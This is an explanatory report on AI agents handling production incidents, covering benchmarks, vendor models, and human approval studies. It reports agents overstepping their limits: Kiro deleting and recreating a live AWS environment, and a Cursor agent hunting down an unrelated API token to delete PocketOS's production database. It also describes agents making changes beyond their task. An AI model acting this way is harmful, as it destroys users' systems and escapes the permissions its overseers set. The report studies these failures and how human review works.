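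The agents repaired at most 2.4% of the faults in the main runs. This understates how well they would do on an ordinary on-call shift, because about six faults were active at any time, each disappeared by itself after four to twelve minutes, and the researchers activated the agent only every two minutes. They also kept the cost of each run under $8, which ruled out the most expensive models. With just five faults in a run, one agent handled 16.7% from start to finish, compared with none in the full test. Comparing the agents with doing nothing is more useful, although each figure averages runs on only three applications.

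Few of these tests include people, so an agent's score doesn't show whether an engineer would have done better. DBA-Bench, a test on live databases cited by Fu and colleagues, is one exception. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

### SRE-1 and the hard production cases

Benchmarks use planted faults because real incidents are private. On 19 November 2026, ResolveAI announced SRE-1, a model for finding the causes of production alerts, which it had trained on real incidents. SRE-1 has 27 billion parameters and is built on an openly available model. ResolveAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the behaviour that earns a reward is strengthened. During training, the model's tools returned only data from before the alert fired, so it couldn't learn the cause from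 what happened later.

The company tested SRE-1 on 49 difficult production cases and ran each one five times. Training raised the pass rate of a single investigation from 6.9% to 38.8%. Five investigations combined matched the strongest frontier model the company tested, at a lower cost.

This is a large improvement, but a single investigation of a hard case was still wrong more often than right. The test covered only finding the cause, not choosing the action. ResolveAI selected the cases, ran the test and sells SRE-1. Outsiders can't easily repeat the measurement because SRE-1 is available only through the company.

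The announcement also states that ResolveAI's product handles "up to 80%" of alerts without calling an engineer, and that customers report up to 95% accuracy in identifying causes. These figures are compatible with the 38.8%, because most alerts are easier than the 49 hard cases and "up to" describes the best result. An operator deciding what to leave to the agent needs both the hard-case result and the overall figures, because a wrong action probably does the most damage in the hard cases, while the average over all alerts mostly reflects the easy ones.

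### Google's faster recoveries

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that using AI to suggest a probable cause to the on-call engineer cut the mean time to mitigate real outages at Google by 10%, based on a comparison of incidents with and without the suggestions. Google also uses AI to generate dashboards for individual incidents, showing relevant measurements and similar past cases. Mean time to mitigate was roughly 44% lower for the incidents these dashboards support. The paper doesn't explain how Google chose the incidents for that comparison, so some of the difference may come from the kind of incident the dashboards cover.

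Both gains came from assisting engineers, who read the suggestion or the dashboard and decided what to do. An engineer who ignored a wrong suggestion might lose a few minutes, but an agent that acts on it changes the system. The 10% and the 44% therefore don't measure how much time AI Operator saves when it carries out a mitigation without approval, or how often it makes matters worse.

Google has a strict test for agents that choose an action. A mitigation counts as correct only if its exact parameters match those in a reference answer that human experts have verified. If the correct action is to roll the payment service back from release 42 to release 41, the agent has to name both the service and release 41. Answering only "roll back" would count as wrong, and so would a rollback to release 40. This is sensible because the API server needs the same details.

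Google collects the reference answers as its engineers handle incidents. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests which actions ended it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. Every night, Google tests its agents on recent incidents reviewed this way. A language model grades the agent's reasoning, but a fixed rule compares the final action with the reference.

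An exact match shows only that the agent would have done what the engineer did. The agent gets no credit for choosing to move traffic away, even if that would have worked as well as the engineer's rollback. It also gets full credit for repeating a rollback that succeeded but removed a security fix. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe this method in detail but publish no score for AI Operator.

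### An Anthropic engineer's experience with Claude

Alex Palcuie works on keeping Claude, Anthropic's AI model, running, and uses it during incidents. In his QCon London talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he calls Claude superhuman at gathering evidence but says it can't yet be trusted to run an incident response. His assessment carries some weight because his employer would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

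On New Year's Eve, the Claude Opus 4.5 service began returning internal errors, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. Claude found the failing image-processing code within seconds. The code had been live for weeks, so Claude looked at the requests that triggered the error and found that each contained exactly 22 images. They came from about 200 accounts, part of a group of roughly 4,000 created in the same period, most of which had not sent anything yet. Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors because this was fraud. Palcuie says that without Claude he would have filed a bug report and not contacted the fraud team that night.

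The failure involves a cache of intermediate results, which Claude's servers save for each prompt so that they don't have to process the whole text again for every new word. When a cache is lost, they have to repeat that work for many prompts at once. On Palcuie's graphs, requests then roughly double, just as the errors appear. Claude concludes each time that traffic has grown and that the service needs more servers.

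Palcuie has corrected Claude on this six or seven times. He can add this case to Claude's instructions, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in the next situation they don't cover. He adds that a new colleague would probably make the same mistake, and that experienced engineers also have to resist blaming the latest release.

The lost cache caused both the rise in requests and the errors. An agent with permission to scale the service would add servers, which might ease the load for a while but could also delay the search for the lost cache or exhaust a resource the servers share. The agents in SREGym failed in much the same way on metastable failures, where they mistook one part of the feedback loop for the whole. Models released since Palcuie's talk may no longer make the cache mistake.

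Palcuie's distinction also helps explain Google's results. Engineers take a long time to gather evidence and Claude does it well, so an agent can make an incident much shorter without choosing the action. Its diagnosis still depends on that evidence, so false or manipulated logs can lead it to the wrong cause.

### Comparing an agent with and without a feature

Many vendors say that their agents learn from past incidents. In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) tested that idea with a controlled comparison, which they say the field usually lacks. They planted faults in a cluster and let an agent respond, sometimes with reports on similar past incidents and sometimes without. They wrote down in advance which results would count as success.

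Each run received a score between 0 and 1, made up of four parts:

$$\text{score} = 0.2 \times \text{detected} + 0.3 \times \text{diagnosed} + 0.3 \times \text{fixed} + 0.2 \times \text{no new damage}$$

Unlike most of the benchmarks, the formula penalizes damage. But it gives 0.8 to an agent that finds and fixes the fault while breaking something else, and it can give 0.7 to one that diagnoses the fault correctly and changes nothing. An operator might prefer the second agent if the first had taken down the payment service.

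Giving agents reports on past incidents raised their score by an average of 3.9 percentage points across three kinds of fault, too little to distinguish from chance in 60 runs. The gain was statistically significant for one of the three, at 5.8 points. Another 360 runs suggested that the number of reports matters less than whether they describe a fault that works in the same way as the current one.

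The errors the researchers caught may matter more than their result. The 19% gain in an earlier analysis came from the selection of incidents, not from the reports. Their small early samples also overstated effects about threefold. Odmark and colleagues argue that published claims about operations agents often come from production records with no comparison. If an agent closes 80% of its alerts, a reader can't tell how many would have cleared without it.

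### Evidence grades, and the one that is missing

Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for each system on a scale from E0 to E4:

| Grade | Type of evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design that nobody has tested | That the design is feasible |
| E1 | A benchmark, including one with planted faults | How accurate systems are compared with one another |
| E2 | Real past incidents, replayed offline | Accuracy on realistic cases, with the benefit of hindsight |
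| E3 | A user study or a deployment | That people use the system |
| E4 | A planned comparison in production that measures both recovery and harm | Whether outcomes improved |

By these definitions, the benchmark scores count as E1. The SRE-1 test is closest to E2, and Google's use of AI Operator on thousands of incidents is E3. Google's experiment with suggested causes is close to E4 because it compared recovery times in production, but the paper reports no measurement of harm.

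A grade applies only to the part that researchers evaluated. If a company uses its data collector in production but tests the diagnosis on old incidents, the diagnosis stays at E2. Similarly, time Google's engineers save with better dashboards can't raise the grade of an agent that acts alone.

Neither of the two surveyed systems with write access has E4 evidence. Nobody has compared similar production incidents with and without their actions while counting both the outages they shortened and the ones they caused. Without that count, an operator doesn't know an agent's harm rate, which is the share of its actions that cause or worsen an outage. The lack of evidence doesn't mean that the two systems are dangerous or that they fail.

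### What a 1% harm rate adds up to

Suppose an agent's harm rate is 1%, so that 99 of every 100 actions do no damage. If the actions are independent, the chance that 200 of them pass without harm is:

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

On average, two of every 200 actions the agent takes do harm, and it has only about a 13% chance of completing 200 without any. At five actions a week, it would reach 200 in about nine months. To have a 90% chance of causing no harm in that time, it would have to do harm in only about 0.05% of actions, or one in 1,900.

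An agent's actions won't be fully independent. An agent that misdiagnoses a lost cache will do so every time, so its harmful actions may come in clusters with long gaps between them. A clean record is therefore less reassuring, because the agent may not have met the situation it gets wrong.

An operator would need about 300 independent actions in a row without harm to be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 1%, and about 5,700 to be equally confident that it is below one in 1,900. Each agent in SREGym had 270 runs without noise. Even if the benchmark had checked every run for damage to other services and found none, 270 runs would have been slightly too few to rule out a 1% harm rate with 95% confidence.

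## What has happened when AI agents changed production systems without review?

In the two best-known cases, an AI agent reportedly deleted something that a live service depended on, and no second person had reviewed the deletion. The first case, in December 2025, interrupted an AWS cost-tracking tool. In the second, in April 2026, a small software company called PocketOS lost its production database for two days. Both cases involved coding agents, which write and change software at a developer's request, rather than on-call agents answering alerts. No operator seems to have published a post-mortem in which an on-call agent made an incident worse, but such a case could easily stay private.

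### Kiro and the AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in one of its two mainland China regions lost access to Cost Explorer, which shows their AWS spending. Two months later, the Financial Times linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". They said the interruption lasted 13 hours.

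An environment is everything a program runs in, such as its servers, settings and network connections. Deleting and recreating one is a common repair on a test system, where rebuilding from stored configuration can be quicker than finding the fault. On a live system, customers have no service until the rebuild finishes. AWS wrote an internal report on the outage but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so outsiders can't check what Kiro was trying to fix or why recovery took so long.

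Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people before it pushes a change, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026). This time it had the permissions of its operator, an engineer with more access than expected. The newspaper's sources said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineer didn't need a second person's approval. If so, the two-person rule didn't apply when the agent worked through an account with enough access.

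Amazon employees also described an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. A senior AWS employee said that in both cases engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

### Amazon's reply

Amazon answered the next day that the cause was user error. It said someone had misconfigured a role, and that the same problem could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It stressed that the interruption affected only one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had inquired about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", so the problem was access control, not AI autonomy. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

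Amazon's statements about the earlier outage are harder to reconcile. Its public reply called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But it had told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error" (quoted by Landymore in *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*) and that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. The full statement AWS sent to The Decoder also refers to "these events" in the plural. Most likely, something did go wrong with Q Developer, but inside Amazon, where no AWS customer would have noticed.

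| Question | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Was an AI tool involved in December? | Yes, Kiro | Yes, but by coincidence |
| What did the agent do? | It chose to delete and recreate the environment | No answer in the public reply |
| How long did it last? | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Why was the change possible? | The agent had its operator's permissions, and nobody else had to approve | Someone had misconfigured a role |
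| Was there a second outage? | Yes, with Q Developer | None that affected AWS customers |
| What was the cause? | Engineers let an agent act without intervention | User error, not AI |

The two sides agree that Cost Explorer went down, that an AI tool was involved and that the access was too broad. They mainly disagree about whether to attribute the outage to the tool or to the access.

### Can it be both user error and agent error?

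If the Financial Times's account is right, the outage would not have happened without both Kiro's mistaken choice to delete and its overly broad role. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, and a smaller repair would have left Cost Explorer running even with the broad role. A second engineer who understood the plan could also have stopped the deletion.

Amazon is right that a script or a person with that role could have deleted the environment, but this explains only why the deletion was possible. An engineer with wide permissions usually also knows that customers are using the system, and would probably have looked for a less destructive fix first. Kiro either lacked that information or didn't act on it.

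Amazon's new peer review rule shows that the company thought it worth having a second person check changes, but not whether the user was to blame. The Decoder suggests that adding safeguards afterwards fits poorly with blaming the user, though a company would sensibly add the same rule after an engineer's mistake.

Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Outsiders can't check this because Amazon hasn't published how many production changes agents and engineers each made, or how many of each went wrong. Two outages in a few months could be a high or low rate, depending on how many changes the agents made.

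Correcting the role is worthwhile for an operator whichever label is right, but it only removes actions the agent shouldn't have had. An agent with a correctly configured role can still choose the wrong action from those that remain, and an access review would not find that error in advance.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder described what happened on Friday 24 April 2026 in a long post on X the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it went like this:

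1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when a set of login credentials didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS.
3. It had no permission to do so, so it searched for a token, a string of characters that works like a password for an API. It found one in a file unrelated to its task.
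4. It sent Railway a single request with that token. The volume held the production database, and Railway's API deleted it without asking for confirmation.

The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane didn't know it could also delete data.

The backups also seemed to be gone, because Railway kept them with the volume. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

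Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands unless the user asks for them. The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, though the post presents it as a confession, because a language model writes such an explanation afterwards from the conversation, and the explanation needn't match what produced the deletion. The reply does confirm that the rules were in the agent's instructions and didn't prevent the deletion.

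### What the founder and the hosting company said

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed, and Railway for an API that could destroy production data in one step. Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, said a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token had called an outdated part of the API (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The dispute resembles the one over Kiro, except that here the customer and the hosting company both contributed to the agent's access.

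Crane and Railway disagree most about whether tokens could be limited. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token, so every token could do anything. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or one project. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. A token limited to one project could still have deleted that project's production data, unless PocketOS had also confined the token to staging.

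Railway restored the database on Sunday. Both sides say it did so within 30 minutes of Cooper and Crane getting in touch. Railway keeps a second set of backups at another site in case a data centre fails. According to Abdelwahab, the ordinary backups had only seemed to be gone because the deletion removed them from the customer's screen.

Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. The company has now added the same delay to the API, which protects customers when a person or an agent picks the wrong token or volume.

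Recovering the data depended on backups that PocketOS hadn't arranged and didn't know about. For more than 30 hours, Railway couldn't tell Crane whether the data was recoverable, and the rental firms had to operate that Saturday without it. Crane later told ABC News that he would still use AI every day but had thought the company was protected.

### How far these cases apply to on-call agents

Developers were using Kiro and the Cursor agent, and no alert had triggered either one. The closest similarity to on-call work is that, according to the AWS employee, engineers had let an agent "resolve an issue", which is also what an on-call agent does, but those engineers started the agent themselves.

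Similar but smaller incidents have involved coding agents. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1673*, a developer reported that an agent running Google's Gemini 3.5 was asked to fix a login but also changed how traffic reached a website, taking it down for 33 minutes. In Blended Labs' *How I took down prod*, an engineer tells an agent to leave an apparent duplicate in the configuration for later, but the agent deletes it. The team recovered in ten minutes because it kept its configuration in Git. The engineer retells the exchange half-jokingly, so its details may not be exact.

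In each of these cases, the agent had a legitimate task but made a change that went beyond what it required. An on-call agent could make the same mistake, for example by deleting a Deployment that looks unused while it investigates the payment service. It can also inherit an engineer's permissions, as Kiro did.

The actions in these coding cases are less relevant to on-call agents. AWS's on-call agent refuses to delete resources even when a person approves, and Google's engineers choose from a short list of standard mitigations. An agent under such limits couldn't have repeated the PocketOS deletion. It could still restart too many pods or roll back to the wrong release, and the coding cases don't show how often that happens.

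### What part AI played in Amazon's retail outages

Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026, including six hours when customers couldn't check out or see prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document written for a meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Both CNBC and the Financial Times saw the document (Fortune, 2026).

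Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error, but said its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have. It denied that AWS was involved or that the company had introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

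AI involvement is therefore established in only one of several incidents, and Amazon hasn't said whether that was the six-hour one. The deleted reference suggests that someone at Amazon saw a wider pattern, but it doesn't include a count or a definition of "assisted".

The wiki incident is the closest of these to on-call work, although the AI tool itself changed nothing. It worked at what Google calls L1, where the tool advises and a person acts, but the person did not stop the bad advice from reaching the production system.

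### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The Microsoft outage disrupted work email for almost a day, and the FAA outage stopped departures across the country and led airlines to cancel more than 12,000 flights, according to Inc. Russia. Mathis (2026) reports in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that experts mostly blamed attempts to fix flaws that AI had found, although many people suspected AI itself.

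AI models now find software flaws much faster than people did, and companies rush to fix them before attackers can exploit them. Microsoft's November security release covered 1,235 vulnerabilities, up from 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company now had to deploy fixes at once instead of testing them as carefully as before (Barmann, 2026, in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*). Companies used to install such fixes on weekend nights but now often do so midweek, when a failure affects more people.

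The surge in software patches is a stronger explanation for the cluster of outages as a whole than for each individual outage. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to a software patch. But Microsoft traced its outage to an old defect combined with a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity, and the Transportation Department blamed a router that a contractor had installed while replacing copper lines with fibre. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found no public proof that patches for AI-found flaws caused all the incidents. Clayton told Congress that nothing so far indicated that they were related, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

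An outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, shows the patching mechanism more clearly. On 5 December 2025, its engineers hurried to protect customers from a vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. They changed a security setting in data centres around the world at once, and 28% of the applications behind the network failed for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company released new software in controlled steps but did not require this for configuration changes. Cloudflare has since decided to require controlled steps for those changes too.

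None of these accounts attributes the trouble to an agent that was operating a service. In those that involve AI, it found the flaws, and the trouble started with the rush to fix them. That rush still makes an on-call agent's work harder, because rolling back a faulty security patch reopens the flaw that the patch closed.

### Why no published case is weak evidence of safety

The clearest published account of an on-call agent causing an outage is hypothetical. VentureBeat describes an agent that monitors a cluster at night and detects an anomaly score of 0.87, above its threshold of 0.75. The agent has access to rollbacks, so it performs one, causing a four-hour outage. The anomaly was a scheduled batch job that the agent had not encountered before. The article calls this a scenario and names no operator. SwissFinanceAI's *Intent-based chaos testing is designed for when AI behaves confidently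 — and wrongly* then retells it as a "recent incident", with the same scores and outage length. A reader who found only the retelling would count it as a real outage, although nobody has shown that it happened.

Real cases can just as easily stay hidden. Operators decide which post-mortems to publish, and they mostly choose those about large outages that customers have already noticed. The public learned about the Kiro incident because Amazon employees talked to a newspaper. Without them, a 13-hour interruption to one service in one region would probably have stayed internal.

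Even a published post-mortem may omit the agent. Amazon attributes the Cost Explorer outage to a misconfigured role, and an engineer could write a seemingly complete report on that cause without mentioning Kiro. A report on a failed rollback could likewise omit who or what chose to roll back. Another VentureBeat article argues that agents are already causing infrastructure failures that companies don't classify as an AI risk. Its author has an interest in the claim because he has filed a patent on a related testing method, but the Kiro case shows how an agent's role could go unrecorded.

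It is also hard to tell whether an agent made an existing outage worse. If payments are already failing and keep failing for twenty minutes after the agent restarts a service, an investigator has to judge what would have happened without the restart. When an agent deletes a healthy database, the cause of the damage is much clearer, which may be one reason the known cases are deletions.

Public databases don't fill the gap because they depend heavily on press reports. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, created its Kiro entry in April 2026, almost four months after the event, and gives only an approximate date for it (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*, 2026). The database added 109 entries of all kinds between February and April (Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026), and Atherton counts 148 more between May and July. These totals are based on when editors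 added the entries, some of which describe older events. They also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody records how many actions agents took without incident.

The entries can also be wrong or out of date. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses AI to write the summaries in its incident monitor. The monitor's Kiro entry describes the agent's changes as unauthorized (OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*), but how much the engineers had authorized is disputed. Its PocketOS entry lists "significant data loss" (OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026), but Tom's Hardware reports that the company got its data back, apparently in full.

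A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the silence proves. Suppose on-call agents had made 20 outages worse so far, and each had a 5% chance of becoming public with the agent's part in it named. The chance that none of them would have become public is:

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If agents had caused no such outages, we would certainly hear of none. That silence is less than three times as likely with no outages as with 20. If each outage had a 50% chance of being published, the chance of hearing about none of the 20 would be about one in a million, so silence would be strong evidence that there hadn't been 20.

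If an agent caused a very large outage, the public would probably hear about it. GitHub and Cloudflare publish detailed reports on their large outages, and it would be hard for them to leave out an agent that had taken them down for hours. The lack of a published case is therefore some evidence that on-call agents haven't been causing disasters at companies like these. It is much weaker evidence that agents haven't caused smaller problems, such as a service staying slow for twenty minutes longer than necessary. Agents have also had few chances to do harm so far. AWS first let its agent change customers' systems in August 2026, and only with a person's approval for each change.

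## Does asking a person to approve each action prevent the outage?

Approval prevents an outage only if the person who gets the request recognizes a harmful action and refuses it. In three 2026 studies of AI agents, people stopped between 14% and 76% of the harmful actions they reviewed. None of the studies involved repairs to a live service, so it isn't clear where on-call engineers would fall in that range. Approval also delays every correct repair. The delay is worth accepting when a mistake could take a service down for many hours or destroy data, or when an engineer is already awake and can answer within a minute.

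### What a request for approval has to contain

Suppose the shop's sale runs overnight and restarting release 42 brings no lasting improvement, so the agent asks the engineer for permission to "roll back the payment service". The engineer agrees, expecting release 41, but the agent's command only undoes the restart and leaves release 42 running. The engineer could not have known this from the request.

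Bala Priya C, in *When Should a DevOps Agent Act Without Human Approval?*, an article for DevOps.com, recommends that a request include the action, the reason, the expected outcome and the risk, so that someone can decide in seconds. The team also needs a plan for when nobody answers. For the payment rollback, a sound request would look like this:

| Part | What the engineer sees | A mistake it can expose |
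|---|---|---|
| Exact command | Return the payment Deployment to revision 7, which holds release 41 | The command undoes the restart, not the release |
| Evidence | Memory use has climbed since release 42, with a link to the graph and a list of other recent changes | The agent has blamed the release for something else |
| Expected effect | At least eight of ten pods stay available, enough for 800 requests a second; current load is 750 | The service has too little spare capacity |
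| Way back | Return to the revision that holds release 42; data written in the meantime stays as it is | Release 41 can't read the current database |
| Expiry | Five minutes, or sooner if load passes 800 or anyone changes the Deployment | The measurements are out of date |

Seeing the exact command helps the approver, but the command can be hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files, found 31 in which the approval request gave the user too little information. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Likewise, an engineer asked to approve deleting four payment pods would see the pods' names but not whether the other six can carry the load.

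*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of how much the content of an approval request affects whether people approve it. The study asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an agent proposed in email, shared documents and purchasing. Each volunteer saw one of four request designs and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's stated rules.

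| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's rules and a log of the agent's earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

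Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the difference from the plain log could be chance. Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful actions. They also refused more harmless actions as the requests became more detailed, and refusing a correct rollback prolongs the outage.

An agent that has misunderstood the situation will also describe the consequence of its action wrongly, so Hossain and colleagues take that description from a separate program that records what the agent actually did. The descriptions were always right in the experiment with volunteers. In a separate test, the program detected 89.2% of 120 harmful steps, so about one in ten would have reached the reviewer without a warning.

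An approval request that shows whether the action can be undone helps the engineer decide how closely to review it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends including this information in each request because two actions of the same type can carry different risks. For example, rolling back the payment service from release 42 to release 41 is usually easy to reverse, but not if release 41 would write records that release 42 can't read.

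An approval needs to expire because the cluster keeps changing while the request waits on someone's phone. If the engineer approves the rollback at 750 requests a second and the load reaches 850 before the command runs, the eight pods that stay up can't handle it. A time limit alone doesn't prevent this, so the program that runs the command should also compare the current load and revision with those in the request. The design by Hossain and colleagues includes a second check if the details of the action change after the review.

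An unanswered request should not count as approval. Glean's *Oncall copilot*, a guide to building an on-call assistant, describes an assistant that escalates any proposal nobody approves in time. The assistant also accepts approvals only from the engineer on call or the owner of the service, which stops other colleagues from approving changes to systems they don't know.

### How often people catch a bad action

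Even a complete approval request doesn't help if nobody examines it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six coding tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they missed 43 of 71 such faults. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

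A visible failure made the programmers more careful, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one fault-free task came in between. These are small numbers, but an engineer who has just watched a restart fail might similarly examine the agent's next request closely and approve the one after it without much thought.

One part of this problem is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In an experiment the report describes, 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as AI-generated, and they were less likely to correct the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. Refusing an agent's plan also takes extra effort, because the engineer can approve it with one tap but has to come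 up with another plan after refusing it.

People who get many approval requests stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one routine request. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check by an AI model blocked 89% of the same commands.

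The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was making the automated check the default. But the company still advises people to review important production changes themselves rather than rely on the check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

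Data from real use also suggests that approvers get fatigued. Claude Code users approve 97% of the individual actions it proposes but reject 39% of its plans. Most of the individual actions are probably harmless, so the 97% doesn't prove carelessness, and users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, the difference suggests that people think harder about one large decision than about many small ones, which is a reason to ask an on-call engineer to approve a short plan with defined steps instead of each action.

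Some people turn off approval requests when they get too many. In the study of file problems, how users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

On-call engineers might do better than Anthropic's testers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares 13 earlier studies of people using AI advice. Nine found automation bias, but the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks like their real work, and the four studies that found none all used such experts. An engineer responsible for the payment service has a stake in the outcome and may get only a few requests a night, but may also be half asleep and under pressure to restore payments. Research hasn't settled whether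 time pressure makes automation bias worse, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists.

### When approval is worth the wait

Approval shortens outages on average when the harm it prevents, spread over all the agent's actions, exceeds the time spent waiting:

$$\text{share of bad actions caught} \times \text{chance of a bad action} \times \text{added outage} > \text{wait}$$

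Suppose 5% of the actions an agent proposes are bad, each bad action adds two hours to the outage, and the engineer catches 60% of them. That share is close to what Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured among people who had to allow or refuse each action of a simulated personal assistant. The gain per action is:

$$0.60 \times 0.05 \times 120 = 3.6 \text{ minutes}$$

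If the engineer takes five minutes to answer, the wait takes more time than approval saves. But if a bad action adds 13 hours, the reported length of the Cost Explorer interruption, the average saving rises to 23.4 minutes per action and approval is clearly worth the wait. With these catch and error rates, approval breaks even when a bad action adds about 2 hours and 47 minutes of outage.

The result also depends on how attentive the engineer is. The following figures assume that 5% of actions are bad and that each bad action adds 13 hours:

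| Share of bad actions caught | Where the share comes from | Gain per action |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | Hossain and colleagues' best request design | 29.6 minutes |
| 60% | Yan's participants, rounded | 23.4 minutes |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers | 5.3 minutes |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | 2.0 minutes |

If waiting for approval takes five minutes and each mistake adds 13 hours to an outage, an engineer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would catch just enough mistakes to make up for the wait. After 50 requests, requiring approval would make the average outage longer.

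In practice, an agent's mistakes won't all be equally bad. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 50 are bad. Forty of those would add 20 minutes each, and ten would add 13 hours each:

$$40 \times 20 + 10 \times 780 = 8{,}600 \text{ minutes}$$

An engineer who catches 60% of both kinds of error saves 5,160 minutes, slightly more than the 5,000 minutes spent waiting for approval. Without the ten severe errors, the engineer would save only 480 minutes for almost the same wait. Whether approval is worth the wait therefore depends on the 1% of the agent's actions that are severe errors. An engineer can easily miss errors this rare, since an agent may complete hundreds of actions before making one.

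The 60% also has to hold for severe errors. An engineer who stops many unnecessary restarts but approves the one command that deletes a database has gained very little. A command to delete a whole environment should at least look alarming, but a rollback that breaks the database looks like any other rollback, so rollback requests need the most detail.

Approval can take less than five minutes if the engineer is already at a screen. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers using the best request design took a median of 33 seconds to decide, so most of a five-minute wait would be spent waking the engineer and getting them to a screen. Once the engineer is there, requiring approval is worthwhile if a bad action would lengthen the outage by more than about 18 minutes. An operator might therefore let an agent try one small repair before anyone is awake but require approval for everything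 it does after the engineer has joined.

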